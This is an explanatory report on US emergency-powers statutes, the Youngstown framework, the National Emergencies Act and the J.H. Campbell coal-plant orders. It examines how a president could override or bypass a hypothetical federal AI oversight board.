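# Emergency powers statutes and independent regulators: how a US president could bypass an AI oversight board

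## Emergency powers and independent regulators: the basic ideas

An independent regulator is an agency or board that Congress has shielded from the president's direction, so that it can license, inspect or punish private companies on its own judgment. An emergency power lets a president respond to a sudden danger, usually faster and with fewer procedural steps than ordinary law allows. The two can conflict when a president wants immediate action but the decision belongs to a regulator that would take months or might refuse. Several federal statutes let the president act anyway. Congress wrote them with wars, embargoes and epidemics in mind, but they also bear on artificial intelligence. The United States has no body that licenses the most capable AI models, though proposals for oversight often include one.

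### What makes a regulator independent

Lawyers usually use "independent" in a narrow sense, for an agency whose leaders the president cannot, by statute, remove for political reasons, as the law firm Paul, Weiss defines it in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. This limit is called *removal protection*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, was the standard example for ninety years. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms. The statute let the president dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), so disagreeing with the president about a merger was not grounds for dismissal.

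Congress created the first modern agency of this kind, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. The usual reasons for the design are practical. Judging a merger or a freight rate takes knowledge that members build up over years in the job. Companies that invest for decades want rules that survive the next election. And a president who faces that election has motives to go easy on a donor or hard on an opponent, which a commissioner with years left to serve has less reason to share. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), describes the arrangement as a bargain: Congress delegates great power on condition that the president does not control it. (The Service is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

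Critics think it was a bad bargain. Caruso (2026), writing for a legal advocacy group in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, objects that the bargain produced officials who set policy, brought cases and judged them with no meaningful check. The Supreme Court has largely agreed with the critics on the constitutional point. In June 2026 it struck down the FTC's removal protection, which left most similar provisions in doubt.

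The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, never had such protection. It sits inside the Department of Health and Human Services, and its commissioner has no fixed term and can be dismissed by the president at will. The FDA's independence comes from practice. Career scientists review the trial data, their superiors usually accept the result, and presidents have mostly thought it unwise to interfere over a single product. This independence can be quite strong in ordinary years, but a president who breaks a custom gives nobody grounds to sue, whereas the FTC commissioner whom President Trump dismissed in 2025 could take the matter to court. After her defeat, most regulators are closer to the FDA's position than they were, and depend on habit and on whatever procedures Congress has written into their statutes.

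### Where a president's emergency powers come from

The Constitution's text contains no general emergency power. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, pointed out that the framers were well aware of emergencies. The only emergency measure they expressly provided for was suspending habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) during rebellion or invasion.

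Presidents have sometimes acted first and looked for legal authority afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) recounts how Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and ordered 22,714 more men into the regular army in the spring of 1861, while Congress was out of session, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In July he told Congress that he had acted on public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress did approve the troops. Theodore Roosevelt later turned this attitude into a doctrine that a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the Constitution or a statute forbids it. His successor, William Howard Taft, believed that a president may do only what a specific grant of power allows.

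In practice, Congress has made the dispute less pressing by granting presidents many emergency powers by statute. From the First World War on, it passed more and more *standby powers*, which become available when the president declares an emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee found about 470 emergency provisions, most of them standby powers. Modern presidents therefore seldom need to claim an unwritten power. They look for a statute instead, and three come up most often.

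The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets out a procedure for declaring national emergencies but by itself gives the president no power over anybody. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1621*, the president may declare a national emergency by a proclamation that must go to Congress immediately. The act does not define an emergency, so the president decides when one exists. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, a declaration activates only those powers in other statutes that the president names, and each emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it continues.

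The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president powers over American industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand supply. Title VII contains various other powers, including the power to demand information from companies. The president can use most of these powers without declaring an emergency, but must judge or find that national defense calls for the action. Over the years, Congress has broadened "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act's main practical weakness is that all but a few of its provisions expire. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according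 to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes a ten-month lapse in 1990 and 1991 and another lapse in the autumn of 2025.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions that have a foreign element, for example by freezing a foreign company's assets. To use these powers, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. Each new threat requires a new declaration. On paper, the act does not cover a purely domestic dispute with an American AI company.

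### Declarations and findings

Declarations and findings are easy to confuse because the president can make either without anyone's prior consent. A *declaration* is a public proclamation that the country is in an emergency. It can activate many statutes at once, and it is subject to the NEA's reporting duties and yearly expiry. A *finding* (or *determination*) states that the conditions written into one particular statute exist. It allows the president to use only the power that statute grants, and it triggers only the duties that statute imposes.

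A finding can be undramatic. In June 2026, with the war against Iran running down American missile stocks, President Trump signed a memorandum determining that constraints in the munitions industry could impair the supply of weapons for national defense (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (CBS News) reports that the memorandum delegated authority under the DPA to the defense secretary so that rival manufacturers could draw up voluntary agreements with the government. The DPA did not require Trump to proclaim an emergency first.

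Some members of Congress want to narrow this gap. H.R. 7688, a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says the change could restrict the executive. The restriction would probably be slight, because a president who can sign a finding can also sign a declaration, and the new requirement would mostly add publicity and a yearly renewal.

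### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

An emergency declaration also cannot give the president a power that no statute contains. President Harry Truman lost on this point in 1952, in a case that American lawyers still use as their main guide to presidential power.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) describes how President Truman seized most of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. After months of failed talks, the steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of the mills and keep them running, with the companies' own presidents staying on as managers for the government. The order cited the national emergency that Truman had proclaimed in December 1950, but it cited no statute that allowed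 the seizure. The government's lawyers admitted that no such statute existed and argued instead that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe.

Truman had lawful alternatives. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed that act over his veto and labor hated it. The DPA then also contained a procedure for seizing property, which the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

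The Court ruled against Truman on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion was blunt: the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and this order came from neither. Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later courts have relied more on his version. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

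1. The president acts with Congress's authorization, express or implied. Presidential power is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the action survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

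Jackson ruled out the first category for the steel seizure because the government had conceded that no statute authorized it. He ruled out the second because Congress had already passed three sets of rules on when the government may take private property, and Truman had followed none of them. Jackson therefore placed the seizure in the third category and found it unlawful.

When Congress sets up an agency and specifies how it must decide a matter, a president who decides that matter by order alone, without relying on a statute, is in Truman's position. A president who can point to a statute is in Jackson's first category, and the dispute is then about what the statute's words cover. Jackson called his grouping "somewhat over-simplified", and the boundaries are unclear because judges often disagree about what Congress has impliedly forbidden.

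He also gave a broader reason for caution. Germany's Weimar constitution let its president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger, and governments used the clause more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain also fought both world wars under sweeping emergency powers, but Parliament granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that such powers are safe only when someone other than the executive controls them. The NEA only partly meets that test, because Congress wrote the powers but the president alone decides when to activate them.

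### Four ways round a regulator

A president has four ways to get a different decision from the one a regulator would make, and they raise quite different legal problems.

In a *suspension*, the president uses an express statutory power to set aside the regulator's rules or take over its function. For example, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for radio transmitters in a national emergency. Because Congress wrote the override, the action starts in Jackson's first category, and a challenger can contest little except whether the statute's conditions are met.

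In *substitution*, the president leaves the regulator's rules alone and settles the matter under a different statute. If an agency were taking a year to review a foreign company's purchase of an American laboratory, a president could block the buyer's transactions under IEEPA and leave the agency nothing to decide. The legal dispute is whether the other statute authorizes the action. If it does not, the president may go straight to the third category.

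With *pressure*, the regulator still signs the decision, but political demands have changed its content or timing. For example, an FDA commissioner might authorize a COVID-19 treatment days after the White House publicly demanded it. The signature is valid and the agency is using its own powers, so a court has little to examine beyond the scientific record, and *Youngstown* is barely relevant.

*Exclusion* leaves the regulator's powers intact but denies it the information or access it needs to use them. Inspectors with a clear legal right to examine a classified AI project cannot do so if the government refuses them security clearances. This may be the hardest of the four for outsiders to see, because it doesn't require an order overruling anyone.

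### Acting where Congress has created no regulator

All four assume that a regulator exists. Congress has so far put nobody in charge of AI, and presidents have made policy by executive order. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training runs, security and safety tests. The order relied on the DPA's power to collect information, and there was no AI regulator for it to bypass. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, also by executive order.

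There are limits to what a president can build this way. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched federal statutes for powers that could support a full system of oversight, which they defined as tracking and licensing the hardware for advanced AI, the creation of models and their release. They found some useful powers, with the DPA, export controls and IEEPA among the most promising, but concluded that a complete system would need new legislation.

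The legal objections differ too. Against an order like Biden's, a company can argue that the old statute does not cover AI. If a court agreed, the order would probably fall into Jackson's second category, where Congress has been silent and a president has some room to act. Suppose instead that Congress had created a board to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This *model board* licenses large training runs, inspects developers, can order a halt and reports to Congress. A president who allowed a training run that the board had halted would be contradicting a procedure set by Congress. Unless a statute clearly permitted the override, the order would belong in the third category, along with Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

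## What a declaration under the National Emergencies Act does

Many of the statutory powers a president could use to override the board are standby powers, which are available only after the president declares a national emergency. Since 1976, the National Emergencies Act (NEA) has governed how a president declares an emergency, how long the declaration lasts and who can end it.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act (NEA) after discovering that it had lost track of earlier emergency declarations. In the early 1970s, the Senate set up a special committee to study the effects of ending the emergency that Truman had proclaimed in 1950, which senators believed was the only one still in effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found three more, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and foreign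 trade in 1971. The forgotten declarations kept many of the about 470 emergency provisions available. After a two-year delay, the NEA ended the powers that rested on the old declarations. It also set a procedure for new ones.

### The procedure, step by step

To declare an emergency, the president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The declaration changes nothing for companies or agencies until the president names the statutes that supply the powers. The president can name them in the proclamation or in a later executive order, which must also be sent to Congress and published in the Register.

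Two proclamations show how narrow a declaration's effects can be. Three days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and listed nine sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. President Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 2020 relied on a section of the Social Security Act that lets the health secretary waive certain Medicare, Medicaid, children's insurance and medical privacy rules. It did not change the FDA's standards for approving drugs.

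A declaration by itself therefore gives the president no powers and does not suspend any regulator. If a president declared an emergency over artificial intelligence and named only Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, the president could suspend the rules for radio transmitters, but every other regulator would keep its powers. The model board would be at risk only if the president named a statute that covered licensing, inspections or halts of AI training.

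While an emergency lasts, the president must send Congress all significant orders issued under it and report every six months on what the emergency has cost. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that wants the act reformed, says presidents have ignored the requirement to report spending. The act contains no penalty for ignoring it.

To renew an emergency for another year, the president only has to publish a notice that it continues and send the notice to Congress in the ninety days before the anniversary. President Biden's only stated reason for renewing the September 11 emergency in 2023 was that the terrorist threat continued. By then presidents had renewed that emergency 22 times. The Washington Times (2019) noted that the emergency President Carter declared over the American hostages in Iran was still in effect in 2019, although the last hostage came home in 1981.

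The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies, but both houses have treated the reviews as optional. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 under its chairman, Frank Church, who had earlier led the special committee. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until 2005.

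### How many powers and how many emergencies

The Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organization, keeps the list usually cited of powers that a declaration can activate. An earlier edition listed 136 powers, of which 123 became available when the president declared an emergency and 13 only when Congress did. By July 2025 the list had 150 powers that a president can activate, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Senate committee's count of 470 used a different method from the Brennan Center's, so the difference between them does not measure how much power Congress has taken back.

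About 48 emergencies were in force in early 2026, judging by the title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Many of them support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, which uses Brennan Center data from late 2025, lists 14 declarations by George W. Bush, 12 by Obama, 11 by Biden in one term, and 21 by Trump, including eight since he returned to office.

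Domestic uses have grown faster. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, found that, excluding orders that relied on IEEPA, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in one year as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. The data cover any executive order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", even follow-up orders, so the count is a better measure of how often a president uses emergency authority in general than of the number of separate emergencies.

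### How Congress lost the power to end an emergency alone

The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by *concurrent resolution*, which both houses pass by simple majority and which never goes to the president. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency.

In 1983 the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* made it unconstitutional for Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, as the NEA had allowed. The attorney general had let Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant facing deportation, stay in the country, and the House had voted to overrule that decision under a statute that let either house do so. The Court held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights it is making law, and that a law must pass both houses and then go to the president for signature or veto. Concurrent resolutions under the NEA had to pass both houses but did not go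 to the president.

In 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a *joint resolution*, which goes to the president. Under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies* section, an emergency now ends early if either the president proclaims it over or a joint resolution ending it becomes law. A president who has just declared an emergency will usually veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. At full attendance that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

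Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the special committee, sponsored the amendment and played down its effect. He argued that if Congress and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse under either kind of resolution. This is hard to accept for the 1976 design, under which a concurrent resolution ended the emergency even if the president objected. Under the amended act, the emergency continues during the impasse. But Mathias had little choice, because *Chadha* had already made the old procedure worthless.

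Congress still passes concurrent resolutions on other subjects. In June 2026 both houses adopted one directing Trump to withdraw forces from the conflict with Iran, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. A White House official replied that such resolutions "have no force of law", while a Democratic House aide said this one was binding (Rimmer, 2026, *Senate votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in rare rebuke*).

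Under the NEA, Congress keeps a fast-track procedure for voting to end a national emergency. A committee has fifteen calendar days to report a termination resolution, and its house then has three days to vote. The other house follows the same schedule. If both pass identical text, the resolution can reach the president in about 36 days, and a Senate minority cannot filibuster it. But each house controls its own rules and can suspend the fast-track procedure, as the House of Representatives has done repeatedly.

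### The border wall emergency of 2019

For the first two years of his presidency, Trump asked Congress for money to build a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress repeatedly refused the sums he wanted. On February 15, 2019, he declared a national emergency at the border. The main statute this made available lets the defense secretary use military construction money for military construction that Congress has not authorized. Trump undercut his own case by remarking, "I didn't need to do this" (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). He said he could have built the wall over a longer period but preferred to do it faster.

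The House voted 245 to 182 on February 26 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41 on March 14. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House tried to override the veto on March 26, but the vote was 248 to 181, 38 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

Six months later Congress passed a second resolution, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate failed to override him, voting 53 to 36 in favor when 60 votes were needed.

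Under the original 1976 act, the Senate vote of March 14 would have ended the emergency after 27 days. Instead, it lasted 23 months. Trump renewed it on January 15, 2021, five days before he left office, and Biden ended it by proclamation on his first day, calling it unwarranted.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies under the act, and one had become law. That resolution passed the House 229 to 197 and the Senate 68 to 23, and Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency. The House vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

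### The tariff votes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Trump declared several emergencies in order to impose tariffs under IEEPA. Over three days that October, the Republican-majority Senate voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Brazil (*US Senate passes bill to terminate Trump tariffs against Brazil*, from Senator Tim Kaine's office), then the one behind the Canada tariffs (*Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, from the same office), and finally the one behind the worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs (*Senate rejects Trump's global tariffs*, from E&E News). An earlier attempt on the worldwide tariffs had failed because two expected supporters missed the vote, according to Fox News' *Senate defies Trump on global tariffs*.

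None of this reached Trump's desk, because House Republican leaders had used a rule change to block votes on the subject. The ban expired in January 2026. Leaders tried to extend it through July, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension. On February 11, the House voted to end the Canada emergency. CBS News' *House votes to rescind Trump's Canada tariffs, with 6 Republicans joining Democrats* called the result largely symbolic, since Trump could veto the resolution. The table compares these votes with the two override attempts of 2019, and its last two columns apply the two-thirds rule to the votes cast.

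| Vote | For–against | Two-thirds would need | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, House override, March 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | 38 |
| Border wall, Senate override, October 2019 | 53–36 | 60 | 7 |
| Brazil tariffs, Senate, October 2025 | 52–48 | 67 | 15 |
| Canada tariffs, Senate, October 2025 | 50–46 | 64 | 14 |
| Worldwide tariffs, Senate, October 2025 | 51–47 | 66 | 15 |
| Canada tariffs, House, February 2026 | 219–211 | 287 | 68 |

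Members of the president's party also risk retaliation from him for voting this way. While the House was voting, Trump wrote that any Republican who opposed tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences" at election time, including in primaries. Some Republicans defended the emergency on its merits. Brian Mast, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (2026) that the vote was about fentanyl and that Democrats were ignoring a real crisis.

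The House resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee and was still there in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 72 (119th)*. By then the Supreme Court had ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump later put new tariffs on Canada under a trade law almost a century old, which gives individual senators no right to force a vote (Everett 2026, *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs*). A president who can find a suitable power outside the NEA avoids even the modest embarrassment of a termination vote.

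### What courts will and will not review

Opponents who lose in Congress usually go to court, where the outcome depends largely on what they ask the judge to decide. Judges have rarely been willing to decide whether an emergency really exists. The NEA does not define an emergency, so they have no legal standard for judging the president's claim. They often treat such a challenge as a *political question*, an issue that the Constitution leaves to elected officials or that the law gives judges no way to resolve.

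Judges are much more willing to decide whether the statute activated by the declaration allows what the president did. The Supreme Court used ordinary statutory interpretation to strike down Biden's cancellation of more than $400 billion in student loans, which relied on the COVID-19 emergency, and then Trump's tariffs. Neither outcome depended on whether the emergency was genuine. A company or regulator that objects to an emergency order will therefore do better to argue that the statute doesn't authorize it than to dispute the emergency.

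That advice fails when the statute has almost no wording to argue about. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions whose only precondition is the declaration. One of them, in the Defense Production Act, waives limits on how the president may direct investment in industry. Trump activated it through his 2025 energy emergency. If no one can review the declaration and the statute sets no further test, a court arguably has no standard left to apply.

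Diamond proposes that judges take a "harder look" at such actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. They could hold evidentiary hearings, allow wider discovery of government documents and check whether the stated reason was a pretext. He points out that the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census after finding the official explanation contrived, and that a judge blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon because the president's claims were "untethered to facts".

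These precedents only partly support Diamond's argument. The law on calling up the Guard sets out factual conditions, so the Oregon judge could test the president's claims against them. Where a statute requires only a declaration, a judge who demanded proof of a real emergency would be adding a condition that Congress left out. Diamond answers that Congress wrote these statutes assuming presidents would use them in good faith. That is probably true, but courts have not yet made good faith a legal requirement.

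### The bills to make emergencies expire

Reformers in both parties have proposed bills that would let the president declare an emergency and act at once, but the declaration would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes that year's ARTICLE ONE Act this way. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced a new version in August 2026. It would require Congress to approve both the declaration and the powers used under it, according to *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Representative Chip Roy, 2026).

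Senator Rand Paul's REPUBLIC Act began in 2019 with a much stricter limit. Emergencies would have ended after 72 hours unless Congress approved them, and approved emergencies would have needed another vote within 90 days. The later version has the same 30-day limit as the ARTICLE ONE Act. A Senate committee approved that version in September 2024, according to his office's *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act* (2024). Neither bill has become law.

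A president can now keep an emergency in force with one-third plus one of the votes in a single house, but under the bills would need a majority in both. The border wall emergency would almost certainly not have won both majorities, since the House voted against it within eleven days. Supporters also argue that the present act relies too heavily on presidents to restrain themselves.

Under the bills, a genuine emergency could lapse because Congress was deadlocked or away, so they include expedited procedures meant to force a timely vote. There is some evidence that Congress would not end emergencies recklessly. In July 2023 the House voted on ending five old emergencies, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and no more than 30 members supported any of the proposals. Still, with dozens of emergencies in force, repeated approval votes would take a lot of time, and a missed one could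 unfreeze a hostile government's assets. A 2025 version of the REPUBLIC Act, inside the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), excludes certain IEEPA emergencies from the new rule.

Any such bill needs a president's signature or a two-thirds majority, and Diamond expects Trump to veto anything that reduces his powers. An expiry rule would also do little to prevent actions that a president can complete within 30 days, because it limits how long a declaration lasts without changing the statutes that the declaration unlocks. The House Democrats' bill does address one of these statutes, in a separate section on the president's war powers under the Communications Act.

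## Statutes that let the executive suspend or take over a regulator's function

A few emergency statutes let the executive set aside the rules or decisions of a named regulator. Three of these, on communications, electricity and nuclear power, set very different conditions for doing so.

### Radio, wires and the internet

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio stations and writes rules for broadcasters and telephone companies. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the president override those rules. Under subsection (c), the president may "suspend or amend, for such time as he may see fit" the FCC's rules for radio stations and other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency", and must judge the step necessary for national security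 or defense. The president may also act to preserve American neutrality, and the wording does not seem to require a proclamation for that.

The FCC normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its choice, while the president can make the same change with a signature. The president can also close radio stations or hand them to a government department. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks federal law, however, the president cannot make a rule that the FCC itself would have no power to make, and a station owner who rejects the government's compensation gets 75 percent of it and may sue for more.

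Subsection (d) covers telephone and telegraph lines. To use it, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States; an ordinary national emergency is not enough. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, according to the U.S. Code. The statute also lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, though *Chadha* probably made that provision ineffective.

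The main use of section 706 was in the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a Defense Communications Board in September 1940, and on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he issued an order on the control of radio stations. A congressional committee noted that the president's First World War power to take over wire systems had lapsed, and Congress extended the act to wire systems in January 1942. The FCC kept an important role because its chairman, James Lawrence Fly, also chaired the board. According to notes in the U.S. Code, President Truman abolished the board and revoked the 1941 order in February 1947, about a year and a half after the fighting ended.

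There is no well-known case since then of a president suspending FCC rules under section 706, but the executive has kept plans for doing so. Under standing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of the White House science office would take charge of radio frequencies as soon as the president proclaimed a war or national emergency. Existing FCC authorizations would continue, but the director could change or revoke them.

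No court has settled whether section 706 covers the internet. In 2010, critics accused the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill of creating an internet "kill switch". The sponsors answered that section 706 already gave the president a broader power to close wire facilities. The act's definition of wire communication supports their reading, since it includes the equipment and services that receive, forward and deliver messages. But Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942, and the Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to find vast powers in old emergency statutes. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the president's powers under the section "sweeping and perhaps troubling", but they are narrower in peacetime than in war because each subsection has its own trigger.

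These powers are even harder to apply to data centers. Every computer server emits a little radio noise, which the FCC limits. A president could perhaps suspend those limits in a national emergency, but that would only allow the servers to emit more noise. Subsection (c) also lets the president close equipment, but only radio stations and devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. A data center that carries internet traffic might count as a wire facility under subsection (d), which applies only during a war or a threat of war. The argument is weaker for a building that only trains AI models, because computing is not communication, though the president might still be able to cut the building's network connections.

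### The power to keep a power plant running

The Federal Power Act of 1935 mostly leaves states to decide which power plants their utilities build and close. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal regulator, oversees wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. As an exception to this division, Section 202(c) lets the secretary of energy order "temporary" connections, generation or transmission during a war, or when the secretary determines that there is an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or facilities, or "other causes".

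The text in the U.S. Code still gives this decision to "the Commission", meaning the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that Congress transferred the emergency power to the energy secretary when it created the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. FERC inherited most of the old commission's other work. The emergency power therefore passed from a regulator to a member of the president's cabinet, with almost the same wording.

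The secretary can act without a hearing or prior notice. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as the emergency requires. Other orders have no fixed limit. A company has little legal reason to resist an order, because obeying protects it from liability for any environmental violation the order requires. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* says this protection survives even if a court later sets the order aside.

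For decades DOE used the power mostly for storms, heat waves and blackouts. A September 2023 order in Texas applied for four hours on each of two days. In rules written in 1981, the department told utilities to solve long-term shortages themselves. DOE used the power for 16 events from 2000 through 2024, and for 23 more between January 2025 and October 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's list.

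Many of the recent orders are traditional. DOE issued 20 orders when Winter Storm Fern hit in January 2026, and none lasted more than 20 days, according to the R Street Institute's *The DOE’s Generator Retirement Policy Needs Guardrails*. The orders that stop old power plants from closing, which began with a coal plant in Michigan, are quite different.

### The J.H. Campbell orders

Consumers Energy, a private utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, on May 31, 2025, about 15 years before the end of its design life. It had worked on the closure for several years with the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states. Both approved the plan, finding that the replacement plants would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting, and would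 more than replace the lost electricity.

On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Consumers Energy and MISO to keep the Campbell coal plant available for another 90 days. He said the region might run short of electricity that summer. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes a scramble to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. It also says DOE had never before issued a section 202(c) order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator.

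Wright issued a second order on August 20. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) recounts that he again found an emergency in parts of the Midwest because of "a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities", and other causes. A third order, issued in November, ran to February 17, 2026, when he signed a fourth. The fifth, issued on May 19, ran to August 16, according to a filing by the Michigan Attorney General. Environmental groups complained in the Public Interest Organizations' filing that it "largely parrots the prior orders it renews". A sixth followed in August. The seventh, signed on November 13, runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027. FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* reports that DOE now also cited a study of the previous winter's severe cold.

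If the seventh order runs its full term, the emergency orders will have kept Campbell open for almost 21 months. That would equal DOE's longest earlier use of the power since 2000, in Virginia from 2017 to 2019. But there DOE acted on a request and kept two coal units available only until a transmission project was finished.

The cost rose with each renewal. The Associated Press' *Trump administration extends order keeping Michigan coal online past closure date* (2025) put the net cost at $80 million through September 2025. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* put it at $259 million by the end of June 2026, after subtracting the $239 million the plant had earned from the electricity market. That is roughly $650,000 a day, consistent with the environmental groups' estimate of more than $600,000. By November, Consumers Energy said it had spent more than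 $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* (2026).

Consumers Energy wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and 10 other states, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. To protect that claim, the company joined the lawsuit over the first order, which Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations brought.

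### What the court decided, and what happened next

The challengers first had to ask DOE to reconsider. DOE did not answer by the legal deadline, so in July 2025 they went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to Utility Dive, DOE told the court that the statute leaves it to the secretary to decide whether an emergency exists. DOE pointed to the statute's broad phrase "other causes".

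In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on September 11, 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for the D.C. Circuit that an emergency under section 202(c) must involve a risk of substantial harm from an electricity shortage and must call for immediate action by DOE in particular. If the state, its utilities or the grid operator can deal with the problem in time, DOE must leave it to them.

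Pillard relied partly on the order of the provisions. Section 202(a) promotes voluntary cooperation between utilities. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection when a state or utility asks for one. Section 202(c) comes last, and she concluded that Congress meant it as a last resort. If DOE could use it for ordinary planning, the limits in the first two provisions would have little effect.

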